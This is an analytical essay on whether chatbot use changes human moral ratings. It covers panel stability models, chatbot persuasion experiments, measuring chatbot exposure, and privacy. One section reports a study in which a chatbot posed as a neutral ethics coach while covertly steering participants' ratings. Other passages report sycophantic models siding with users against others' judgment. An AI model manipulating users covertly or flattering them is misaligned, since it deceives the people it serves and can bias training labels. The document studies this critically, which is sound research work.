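β measures how well people's earlier answers predict their third. It is 0 if they answer at random, and approaches 1 if they are very consistent. φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer rather than the first. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 fits active updating. α is a constant that is the same for everyone.

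Suppose that β is 0.8 and α is 0.9. For the rater who answered 5 and then 4, the equation predicts 0.9 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.5 if φ is 0.5, as it would be for a settled disposition. If φ is 1, it predicts 0.9 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.1. If φ is 0.6, it predicts 4.42, which is much closer to 4.5 than to 4.1.

### Most changes did not last

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items on opinions and behaviour. For each item, they tested whether the equation fitted the data better with φ free to vary or fixed at 0.5. The fixed version fitted better for 75 items (about 40%), which therefore showed no sign of lasting change. These included many questions on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, so for most items, an answer from two years ago predicted a person's present answer hardly better than one from four years ago. This fits the retest correlations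 for moral questions, which hardly fell as the gap between answers grew.

The question about abortion after a rape, for example, had a φ of 0.62, higher than three quarters of all items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it yes or no in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all of these changes were noise around a settled disposition, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given their new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

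Eighteen is probably too low, however. If some people changed their minds for good, there were fewer than 257 whose changes were noise, and fewer than 129 of those would repeat their new answer by chance. Let *x* be the number of people whose view really changed, and suppose they all repeated their new answer. Then

x + (257 − x) / 2 = 147,

which gives *x* = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most items and no more than 5% on any. If the same correction applies to the other items, these limits should be about twice as high. Most of the observed change would still be noise or temporary.

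Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, found a similar pattern in Germany. They put 47 questions to about 400 members of an online panel in three waves, two to three months apart. In these preliminary results, only four items showed lasting change, and they concerned prominent or sensitive matters, including abortion and attitudes towards foreigners. Lasting change should be less common over a few months than over several years, but the shorter intervals are closer to those a study of raters might use.

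Kiley and Vaisey conclude that researchers shouldn't infer lasting change from two waves, because two waves aren't enough to distinguish it from temporary change. Three waves are enough, but, as in the dilemma study, they don't separate temporary changes of opinion from measurement error.

### Changes that the test can miss

A low φ doesn't necessarily mean that people's views hardly move, because noise also pulls φ towards 0.5. Suppose that settled views account for a share *s* of the variance in people's first answers and noise for the remaining share *n*. Let *d* be the variance of lasting changes between one wave and the next, in the same units, and suppose these changes are unrelated to people's earlier views. Then

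φ = (sn + d) / (2sn + d).

Without noise, any lasting change would make φ equal to 1. If all the instability in the dilemma study was noise, its correlation of 0.66 implies that *s* was 0.66 and *n* was 0.34. If people's views then moved by a third of a standard deviation between waves (about two thirds of a point on the seven-point scale), *d* would be 0.11 and φ only 0.6. Lasting change would make up 14% of the variance in the observed changes. So Kiley and Vaisey can be right that most observed change is temporary, even if the lasting part is large enough to matter to someone training a model on the ratings.

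φ can also be too high. If the first interview makes opinions firmer, people's second answers contain less noise than their first, and predict the third better even if nobody's view has changed. Noise may have fallen from 40% to 26% of the variance after the first wave of the dilemma study. A drop of that size would be enough to raise φ above 0.6.

φ has a more serious limitation for research on AI influence. Like a test-retest correlation, it isn't affected by a change that is the same for everyone. If the same few chatbots made every rater one point stricter about the nurse, the shift would appear in α, and φ would stay the same. The group's average would also show the change, as long as the same people kept answering.

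Small lasting changes can also add up. If every two years a different 1.6% of people change their minds about abortion after a rape, about 16% will have done so after twenty years. The GSS panels followed each person for only four years.

### Issues and people that did change

Lasting change was more common on some issues, and all six questions on gay rights showed signs of it. Between 2006 and 2014, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage, as did some Republicans, and Kiley and Vaisey think this attention led unusually many adults to reconsider. Support for legalising marijuana also shifted in those years, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. In a study of raters, a moral issue prominent in the news could therefore produce lasting changes that have nothing to do with chatbots.

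Some answers changed because the thing people were judging had changed. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest φ of all 183 items. φ was 0.95 in the panel that began in 2008, when the president changed between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that began in 2010, when Obama was in office throughout. A question about whether "AI assistants" give responsible advice would have the same problem, since raters would be judging different systems each time.

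Of the 108 items with any sign of lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older people in how much they changed. Younger people changed more on 14 of these. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, for example, people over 30 showed no sign of lasting change. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because they hadn't had to consider the question before. Results from a national sample may therefore understate how much a young pool of raters would change, especially on questions that are new to them.

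Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change on several moral questions that weren't especially prominent at the time, including abortion after a rape and the morality of sex before marriage. Halpern-Manners found signs of conditioning on the question about sex before marriage, so the first interview may have caused some of the lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey count such changes as updating, because a view that changes in response to a survey has still changed. They doubt that conditioning explains their results as a whole, since people trying to appear consistent would have contradicted themselves less often. But a researcher would still have to rule out the survey as the cause before concluding that a chatbot had made a rater's view of sex before marriage stricter.

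## A chatbot instructed to shift moral ratings

Researchers can have people talk to a chatbot and compare their moral answers before and after, instead of waiting for the answers to change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young people in Hong Kong discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. They concluded that a five-minute conversation can change a moral judgment for at least two weeks. The evidence for a change on the day is fairly good, but the evidence that it lasted is much weaker.

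### Eight scenarios and two chatbots

Participants went through eight rounds in a laboratory. Each round began with one sentence describing a wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral this was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same scenario again. The chatbot discussed the scenario in four rounds. In the four control rounds, a different chatbot made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight scenarios a third time.

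The instructions for the first chatbot described it as a neutral ethics coach, but told it to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. It was told to bring up considerations such as pressure on the wrongdoer or reversible harm to make people more lenient, and foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's role to make them stricter. It had to present these as questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was steering people.

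All 47 people who returned had rated at least one discussed scenario above 5, and 26 of them had also rated one below 5. These are the average ratings of those 26.

| Scenarios | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

For the discussed scenarios, both later ratings differed significantly from the first. The control ratings hardly moved.

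The chatbot shifted punishment ratings less consistently. They moved slightly in its direction right after the conversations, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control scenarios had disappeared. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the last was significantly higher than the first. When it argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot concerned immorality, not punishment.

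Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they weren't aware of the attempt to influence them. But someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it, and the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. Noticing might not have protected them anyway. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 Prolific participants discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Warnings about the flattery changed how participants saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

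### Regression to the mean

The chatbot argued against high ratings and against low ones, so the ratings would have moved in its direction even if nobody had listened to it. The reason is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by less extreme ones when measurement is noisy. A participant who gives the manager an 8 may think he deserves an 8, or she may think he deserves a 7 and have answered harshly in her 13 seconds. Among the high ratings, more will be too high than too low, so they will tend to fall the next time. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason.

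The size of this effect depends on how noisy the ratings are. If *r* is the test-retest correlation, the expected second rating is

mean + *r* × (first rating − mean).

Sacrificial dilemmas rated a week apart had an average correlation of 0.66, and the 47 people who returned gave an average first rating of 6.06. With these figures, noise alone would produce second ratings of

6.06 + 0.66 × (7.49 − 6.06) ≈ 7.00

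for the scenarios that participants had rated high, and

6.06 + 0.66 × (3.19 − 6.06) ≈ 4.17

for those they had rated low. The high ratings would fall by about 0.5 and the low ones would rise by about 1.0. Over two weeks, the actual ratings fell by 0.5 and rose by 1.5. Noise could therefore account for the whole shift towards leniency and about two thirds of the shift towards strictness. The remaining half point is within the range of chance for 26 people whose final ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.

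This illustrative calculation combines two studies, and its results are probably near the upper end of what noise could explain. Some ratings are high because the act is worse, and that part of a rating persists when people answer again. This effect may be small, because the researchers chose eight scenarios that had similar average ratings in a pilot study. If the correlation were 0.8, noise would lower the high ratings by only 0.3 and raise the low ones by 0.6. People also answer more consistently after five minutes than after a week, so noise should explain less of the change measured right after the conversations.

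### Why flat control ratings don't settle the matter

The steady control average makes it unlikely that participants became stricter or more lenient with repeated questioning. It doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because the control scenarios included both high and low ratings, which regress in opposite directions. If a participant's average ratings for two control scenarios move from 7.5 to 7.0 and from 3.5 to 4.0, their combined average stays at 5.5.

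The *persuasion index*, the researchers' overall measure of the chatbot's influence, has the same weakness. For discussed scenarios, they divided each change by the first rating and counted it as positive if it went in the chatbot's direction. For control scenarios, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. If the two ratings above belonged to discussed scenarios, the index would be

(0.5/7.5 + 0.5/3.5) / 2 ≈ 0.10.

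If they belonged to control scenarios, it would be

(−0.5/7.5 + 0.5/3.5) / 2 ≈ 0.04.

Identical ratings would therefore produce a higher score in the persuasion condition even if no one had been persuaded. The actual scores after two weeks were 0.16 for discussed scenarios and 0.03 for control scenarios. That difference is larger than the one in this example, but some of it comes from how the researchers defined the index.

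### The check in the supplement

Teng and colleagues knew about the problem and state that supplementary analyses rule it out. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, then compared each group with the discussed scenarios on the same side. This comparison is much better because noise should move the control and discussed ratings in the same direction.

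The check supports their conclusion about the ratings given right after the conversations. Ratings of the discussed scenarios changed significantly while ratings of the control scenarios didn't, and the difference between them was significant for leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). Discussing a scenario with the chatbot probably did change people's ratings of it that day.

It is less certain that the chatbot's arguments caused the change. A participant who had just spent five minutes on small talk could easily repeat her first rating, including any error in it, while one who had spent that time discussing the manager would be more likely to judge him afresh. Fresh judgments of scenarios with extreme first ratings tend to be less extreme. A third chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have shown how much of the change came from reconsidering it.

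After two weeks, the check no longer supports the researchers' conclusion. The control ratings that began above 5 fell significantly between the second and third ratings, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The corresponding discussed ratings didn't change significantly, which they take as evidence that the persuasion persisted. But if the control ratings fell while the discussed ratings stayed the same, the gap between them shrank.

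For example, suppose the discussed ratings went from 7.5 to 7.0 to 6.8, and the high control ratings from 7.5 to 7.5 to 6.9. The discussed ratings would have been steadier after the conversation, as in the experiment, but the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. Showing a lasting effect would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the third in both groups. The researchers report neither that comparison nor the averages of the divided control groups. For scenarios first rated below 5, the groups didn't differ significantly in how their ratings changed after the conversation, and that test involved only about 20 people.

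The high control ratings might also have fallen because participants had heard arguments for leniency about other scenarios and some applied them to the control scenarios. That would be a lasting effect of the chatbot, but a comparison with the control ratings would hide it. Distinguishing this spillover from noise would require a separate group that never used the persuasive chatbot.

The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is also doubtful. Teng and colleagues base it on larger effect sizes, but the ratings didn't change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up. Noise could produce some growth too, since people gradually forget their first answers and stop repeating them.

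When a scenario's first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot was supposed to choose a direction at random. These scenarios could avoid the problem if the choice was truly random, because a rating in the middle has no strong tendency to regress either way. But the chatbot made the choice itself during the conversation, and may have followed whichever way the participant was already leaning. It would have been safer for the researchers' own software to choose the direction with a random number.

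### Experiments that assign the direction at random

A researcher can remove the problem by randomly choosing which way the chatbot argues, regardless of the participant's first answer. Suppose regression to the mean lowers a set of high ratings by 0.5, arguments for leniency lower them by a further 0.4, and arguments for strictness raise them by 0.4. Ratings then fall by 0.9 in the group that heard arguments for leniency and by 0.1 in the other group. The 0.8 difference is the combined effect of the arguments, because regression lowers both groups' ratings equally.

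Lyu and colleagues assigned their rule-based and consequence-based chatbots at random in this way. They scored the answers by a method called process dissociation, which uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings a large benefit and ten in which it brings little. If *h* is the share of the first kind in which a person rejects the harm, and *k* the share of the second kind, then

U = *k* − *h* and D = *h* / (1 − U).

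U measures how much the person responds to consequences, and D measures how much she rejects harm regardless of consequences. Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 acts with little benefit and 5 of the 10 with a large benefit has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83.

People who talked to the rule-based chatbot moved from −0.23 to 0.60 on a standardised version of D, and were at 0.37 two weeks later. People who talked to the other chatbot moved from −0.24 to 0.60 on U, and were at 0.44 two weeks later. Both groups kept roughly three quarters of the initial shift. The groups had similar scores before the conversations, so this is considerably better evidence for a lasting effect than the Hong Kong experiment, even allowing for people remembering their earlier answers.

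The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, compared both chatbots with a group that used no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered U by 0.75, while the consequence-based chatbot raised U by 0.67 and left D about the same. Participants also rated 11 policies that the chatbots hadn't been set up to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The researchers estimate that by strengthening people's attachment to rules, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of these policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The increase in U from the consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect.

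That estimate is less certain than the shifts in D and U. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but couldn't assign attachment to rules at random. If people with a high D also differed in other ways that affect their views on vaccination, the estimate would be inaccurate. The policy results suggest but don't prove that a chatbot can influence judgments of matters it hasn't discussed.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary cases in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, a man has promised an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In their second study, 490 people in the UK judged one such dilemma on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. They then tried a chatbot on other problems, received advice on the original dilemma, and judged it again. The researchers had prepared the advice and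 assigned its direction at random. Among people who had used a helpful chatbot, advice to be generous moved answers about 6 points towards generosity, and advice to be selfish moved them about 18 points towards selfishness.

Other participants had used a chatbot that gave useless answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They trusted it much less, but its advice on the dilemma moved their answers about as much. In a third study, with 663 people, selfish advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction.

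Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, rather than being persuaded by its reasons. But the case for taking the extra $100 is obvious, so advice given without reasons may have led people to think of the reasons themselves. The study also had no delayed follow-up, so a participant who moved her slider to go along with the advice may have returned to her first view soon afterward. Still, if deference is common, asking a rater why she changed her mind won't reliably show whether she was convinced.

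### From deliberate persuasion to ordinary advice

These experiments show that a chatbot can change moral ratings when researchers set it up to do so, but not how often ordinary chatbots have this effect on people who ask for help with their own problems. The Hong Kong participants had already been using generative AI for about 26 months on average, so it may have influenced even their first ratings. Teng and colleagues recorded how often participants used AI, but they don't report whether frequent users were easier to sway.

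The most important difference is that the Hong Kong chatbot argued against people's first ratings, whereas ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

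Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got one that affirmed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical, and it didn't follow up with participants later. But it suggests that everyday chatbot use may strengthen people's existing views of their own conduct rather than reverse them.

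The direction of a chatbot's influence on a pool of raters matters as much as its strength. A chatbot that argued every rater towards the midpoint would make their ratings more alike, and might leave the average unchanged. A chatbot that agreed with every rater would tend to preserve or widen their disagreements. A popular chatbot would be more likely to create a shared bias in the training labels if it consistently favoured one side, as each chatbot did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Affirming chatbots could still bias training without changing any rater's moral views. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues considered the affirming answers better, and raters with the same preference would reward newer models for flattery.

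Chatbots in everyday use could influence moral judgments less or more than these experiments suggest. They aren't instructed to move a rating from 7 to 6, and users can ignore them or close the window. But users may also return to them for months, and they choose to ask about problems that matter to them. The experiments also mostly measured judgments of the same cases people had just discussed. A rater who consults a chatbot about her brother's gambling debts might change her mind about the debts without changing how she rates a nurse's comforting lie.

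## Four weeks of ChatGPT use joined to surveys

To find out whether chatbots influence people in everyday life, researchers need to link each person's chatbot use to their answers on repeated surveys. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for 981 people in the US over 28 days. They studied loneliness and dependence on chatbots, not moral judgments, but a study of raters could borrow much of their method.

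### Nine conditions and one month

The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, for a total of nine conditions. One version communicated only by text, one spoke in a formal and composed manner, and one spoke expressively and responded to the user's emotions. Some participants could discuss anything, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal (what they were most grateful for) or non-personal (ideas for budgeting).

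The system automatically recorded more than 300,000 messages. Because the researchers had issued the accounts, they could match each person's messages to that person's questionnaires without asking anyone to export a chat history. Participants reported their mood before and after each day's conversation and completed longer weekly questionnaires on loneliness (scored 1 to 4), contact with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use of it, such as losing sleep (1 to 5). The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, so the starting values already include any effect of that week.

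Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. These figures are estimates because the researchers had to infer the time from the messages.

### Assigned conditions and chosen use

The table shows differences in scale points at the end of the study, after adjusting for people's starting values, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot.

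| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these differences are small but statistically significant. People who used the chatbot more also had less contact with family and friends.

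The researchers randomly assigned who got a voice and who got personal topics, so people's circumstances can't explain who ended up in which group. But participants chose how long to talk. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may talk to the chatbot more because he is lonely, and by the fourth week he could be among the heaviest and loneliest users even though the chatbot didn't make him lonely. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start doesn't help, because the breakup came later. A study of moral judgments would have the same problem. A rater who is getting divorced may consult a chatbot more often and also become more lenient about broken promises, with neither change causing the other.

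The first three rows of the table don't show purely causal effects either, despite random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for daily time, which the assigned version affected. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was probably keener on the chatbot than someone who spent ten minutes with a more engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares keen text users with less keen voice users, which could make text look worse than it is.

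The table shows roughly how much this matters. Without the adjustment for daily time, the difference in dependence in a linear regression would be about −0.11 + 0.10*d*, where *d* is the gap in daily use between the two groups in standard deviations. The advantage of the expressive voice would shrink, and would disappear if the gap of 1.8 minutes a day equaled 1.1 standard deviations. The simplest causal estimate would leave out daily time and compare the groups as the researchers assigned them.

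Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the decrease.

### Whom people choose for personal conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed another question put to the same 981 people. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

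| Assigned topics | Chose a chatbot: before | After | Chose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The overall rise could have come from something else that happened that month, but the differences between topics are harder to explain that way. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters probably made people more willing to do so again. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI system or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a person.

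The three groups in the 28-day results already differed at the start, at 31.6%, 24.9% and 20.2%. If each group had about 330 people, chance would produce gaps this large only about four times in a thousand. Dropout may explain the differences. The final sample included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and more for other reasons. People who dislike discussing their lives with a chatbot may have given up more often when their daily prompts were personal. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the remaining groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

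Using the logs, Shi and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end if theirs had often validated their feelings, or if they had often shared problems with it. These associations may not be causal, because someone who enjoys confiding in a chatbot will give it more feelings to validate.

If personal conversations lead to more of them, a rater's use at the start of a study will be a poor guide to her use a year later, so researchers will need to measure this exposure at every wave. Choosing an adviser isn't a moral judgment, and neither analysis tested whether participants' moral views had changed.

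### What each record leaves out

Fang and colleagues had the advantage of providing the chatbot themselves. Researchers who want to follow raters' ordinary chatbot use have several other options, each with different gaps.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated frequency | Use of any product, as far as the person remembers it | Forgotten or embarrassing use, and most details |
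| Exported chat history | What the person and the chatbot wrote, and when | Other accounts and products, and probably deleted chats |
| Web tracking | Visits to many sites, including several chatbots | Often the conversations themselves, and use on devices without the tracker |
| Logs from a study's chatbot | Complete records of one account | Everything people do in their own accounts |

Survey questions are the easiest to repeat over a long period. The twelve-month Character.AI panel could include questions about people's chatbot use in both waves without access to their accounts. A question can also cover a chatbot the researchers had never heard of.

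The last gap in the table may have been large in the 28-day study. Before it began, nearly half of the participants typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and about a third used other assistants as often. If they continued in their own accounts, the study's logs didn't include those conversations. People may also avoid asking their most private questions in an account that researchers can read.

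Studies can also miss an assistant built into a rater's work software, because it won't appear in her personal chat history and she may not think of it as a chatbot when she answers a survey. She may come across AI text in a search summary or a friend's message too, but her largest source may be the job itself. Someone who compares 200 AI answers a day, some of them about family duty or honesty, reads far more moral advice from AI than most people ask for. Her employer could count those answers from its records, but a study of personal use alone would classify her as unexposed if she never used a chatbot at home.

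### Reported and logged use in Delft

Voncken's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers with exported chat histories. Voncken recruited people through a company intranet and Instagram, and 93 took the survey. He compared the answers of 24 of them with 24 exported histories, using the same categories for both.

The survey and the logs roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT. People reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs recorded, but the minutes per session were similar. The two sources differed much more on how people used it. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph long was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, and the share whose typical prompt was a single short sentence was 42 points lower. The median number of kinds of task per person was four in the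 logs and two in the survey. Voncken counted a task in the logs only if it accounted for at least five prompts and a tenth of the person's total, so a single stray question can't explain the gap.

People may forget short exchanges. If so, a survey would miss many moral questions, because they can be as short as "Is it wrong to skip my cousin's wedding?" But the groups were small and may have consisted of different kinds of people. For example, the logs contained more coding, perhaps because programmers were more willing or able to export their data.

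The agreement on the amount of use also doesn't show how accurate the individual reports are. To protect participants' anonymity, Voncken didn't link anyone's survey answers to their chat history, so he could compare only the two groups. As with average ratings, the groups can match even when individual reports contain large errors, because the errors can cancel out. A study that relates each rater's use to her own moral judgments needs accurate individual reports.

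### How errors in exposure shrink an effect

Let *T* be a rater's true number of conversations about moral questions each week, and let *X* = *T* + *E* be the number she reports, where *E* is a random error unrelated to her true use or her moral views. If each conversation changes her rating by β on average, a regression on the reported numbers will estimate

β × Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

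The fraction is the *reliability* of the measure, the share of the variance in reports that comes from real differences between people. It is 1 when there is no error and approaches 0 as the errors become much larger than the differences. The shrinkage has the same cause as regression to the mean. Many of the raters who reported the most use overstated it, so their judgments have changed less than we would expect from their reports.

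Suppose each weekly conversation lowers the rating of the nurse's comforting lie by 0.10 points. If both true use and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, both variances are 4, and the estimate is

−0.10 × 4 / (4 + 4) = −0.05.

A rater with eight such conversations a week would really give a rating 0.8 points lower than a rater with none, but the estimate implies a difference of only 0.4. The researcher would need about twice as many raters to detect the weaker relationship equally reliably. Random noise in the moral ratings also makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't shrink the estimate on average.

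The shrinkage can be much worse when researchers compare changes in use with changes in judgment. A heavy user in March is usually still a heavy user in June, so most of her true use cancels out when the researcher subtracts one wave from the other. The errors don't cancel if they are independent. If true use at the two waves correlates at 0.8, the variance of the true change is 2 × (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 1.6, while the variance of the combined errors is 4 + 4 = 8. The estimated effect is then

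−0.10 × 1.6 / (1.6 + 8) ≈ −0.017,

a sixth of its true size. Following the same people removes stable differences between them, but it can also remove most of the information about their exposure. A rater who overstates her use by the same amount every time is less of a problem, because that error does cancel.

Reporting errors can also inflate an estimated effect. If every rater reports exactly half of her conversations, each reported conversation stands for two real ones, and the estimate doubles to −0.20. Errors related to people's moral views could distort the estimate in either direction. For example, a rater who has come to disapprove of chatbots may also start to understate how much she uses them.

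If some raters provide both reports and logs, a researcher can estimate the reliability of the reports and divide the shrunken effect by it. This works only if the errors are random, the logs cover most of those raters' AI use, and those raters report about as accurately as the others.

### Who hands over their conversations

Of the 93 people who started Voncken's survey, 80 finished it, 51 visited the page for donating their data and 24 uploaded a chat history. Those 24 were 30% of the people who finished, even though a voucher lottery was open only to people who uploaded. Some of the rest may have objected to sharing their conversations, and others may have given up on the procedure, which involved requesting an export, waiting for an email and finding the right file in a compressed folder.

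A company that runs a chatbot can study its users' conversations without asking them to upload anything. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) showed users a short pop-up survey and linked their answers to OpenAI's internal user identifiers. They received 4,076 responses, but could compare survey answers with automated classifications of conversations for only about 400 users who had answered and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while the conversations came from a voice mode that OpenAI had at first offered only on mobile devices.

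Participants in the 28-day study had to share their conversations and received $100 for completing it. Paying people this way makes the logs more complete, but it doesn't show how many raters would agree to share conversations from their own accounts.

Raters who refuse to share their ChatGPT histories may seek more moral advice from it than those who agree. A rater who has asked a chatbot whether to end an affair has more reason to withhold her history than one who has asked about spreadsheets. If many raters withhold theirs for this reason, the shared logs will contain too little moral advice, and the study may find no effect because the people most likely to show one aren't in it.

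To test whether asking for logs drives raters away, researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of them and compare how many in each half return. With exported histories, they can also wait until the last wave to ask, because an export includes earlier conversations. Waiting ensures that the request doesn't cause anyone to drop out before the last wave, though it misses people who have already left. Researchers can't wait with web tracking, because it has to start before the behaviour it records.

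### Counting messages or classifying conversations

A message count has the same weakness as time spent with a chatbot, and can even rank raters in the wrong order by their exposure to moral advice. Suppose one rater has 300 conversations about code in a month and one about whether to report a colleague. Another has 20 conversations, eight of them about how much she owes her ageing mother. If the conversations are equally long, the first rater's message count is about 15 times the second's, but the first has had an eighth as many conversations about a moral question. Even an accurate message count therefore measures moral advice with a lot of error, which can shrink an estimated effect just as poor recall does.

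A small group may also have habits very different from the average. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users rarely or never showed most of these signs, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Moral advice might be similarly concentrated, in which case most heavy users would get little of it.

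Classifying conversations by topic would help to find people who discuss moral questions. In the 28-day study, one language model summarised each conversation in a sentence, and a second assigned the summary to one of 15 topics. Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations among people with personal prompts and 9.6% among those who could discuss anything. But general topics are too broad for research on moral judgments. A category such as "advice and suggestions" could include both a dinner recipe and a question about lying to a friend. Separating personal from non-personal prompts doesn't solve this, because both kinds can raise moral questions. The non-personal prompts asked whether to support local or overseas charities and whether to confront a noisy neighbour, while a personal prompt about gratitude needn't raise a moral question.

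A study of raters would therefore need a classifier that identifies moral questions and records which side the chatbot argued for. If it argued for honesty in half of a rater's conversations and for kindness in the other half, the effects on her view of the nurse might cancel out, and the number of conversations would not predict any change in her view. With a record of the side argued, the researcher could test whether raters move towards the side they hear more often.

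Classifiers also make mistakes, some of which depend on how much a person writes. In the 28-day study, Phang and colleagues checked messages and exchanges separately and flagged a conversation if any of them showed a given sign, which they note can produce too many false alarms in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, with independent errors, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations but 39% of fifty-message ones. A rater who has long discussions about code could then appear to receive a lot of moral advice. For their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT users, Phang and colleagues had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole. This keeps false alarms from accumulating, but it may miss a single moral question in an hour of debugging.

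## Privacy when chat logs are joined to rater records

Joining raters' chat logs to their moral judgments creates a file that is much more sensitive than either record alone. The rater who scored the nurse's comforting lie 5 in March and 4 in June might have asked a chatbot in April whether to tell her dying father that her brother was in prison. Her ratings alone show only what she thinks of an invented nurse. Joined to the chat, they appear to show a named worker becoming stricter about lying to families in the weeks after she considered lying to her own. Anyone who read the file would have a record of her moral views and an explanation for the change drawn from her private life. That explanation could easily be wrong, since a one-point change is well within the noise. The file also contains private information about her father and brother, whom nobody asked for permission.

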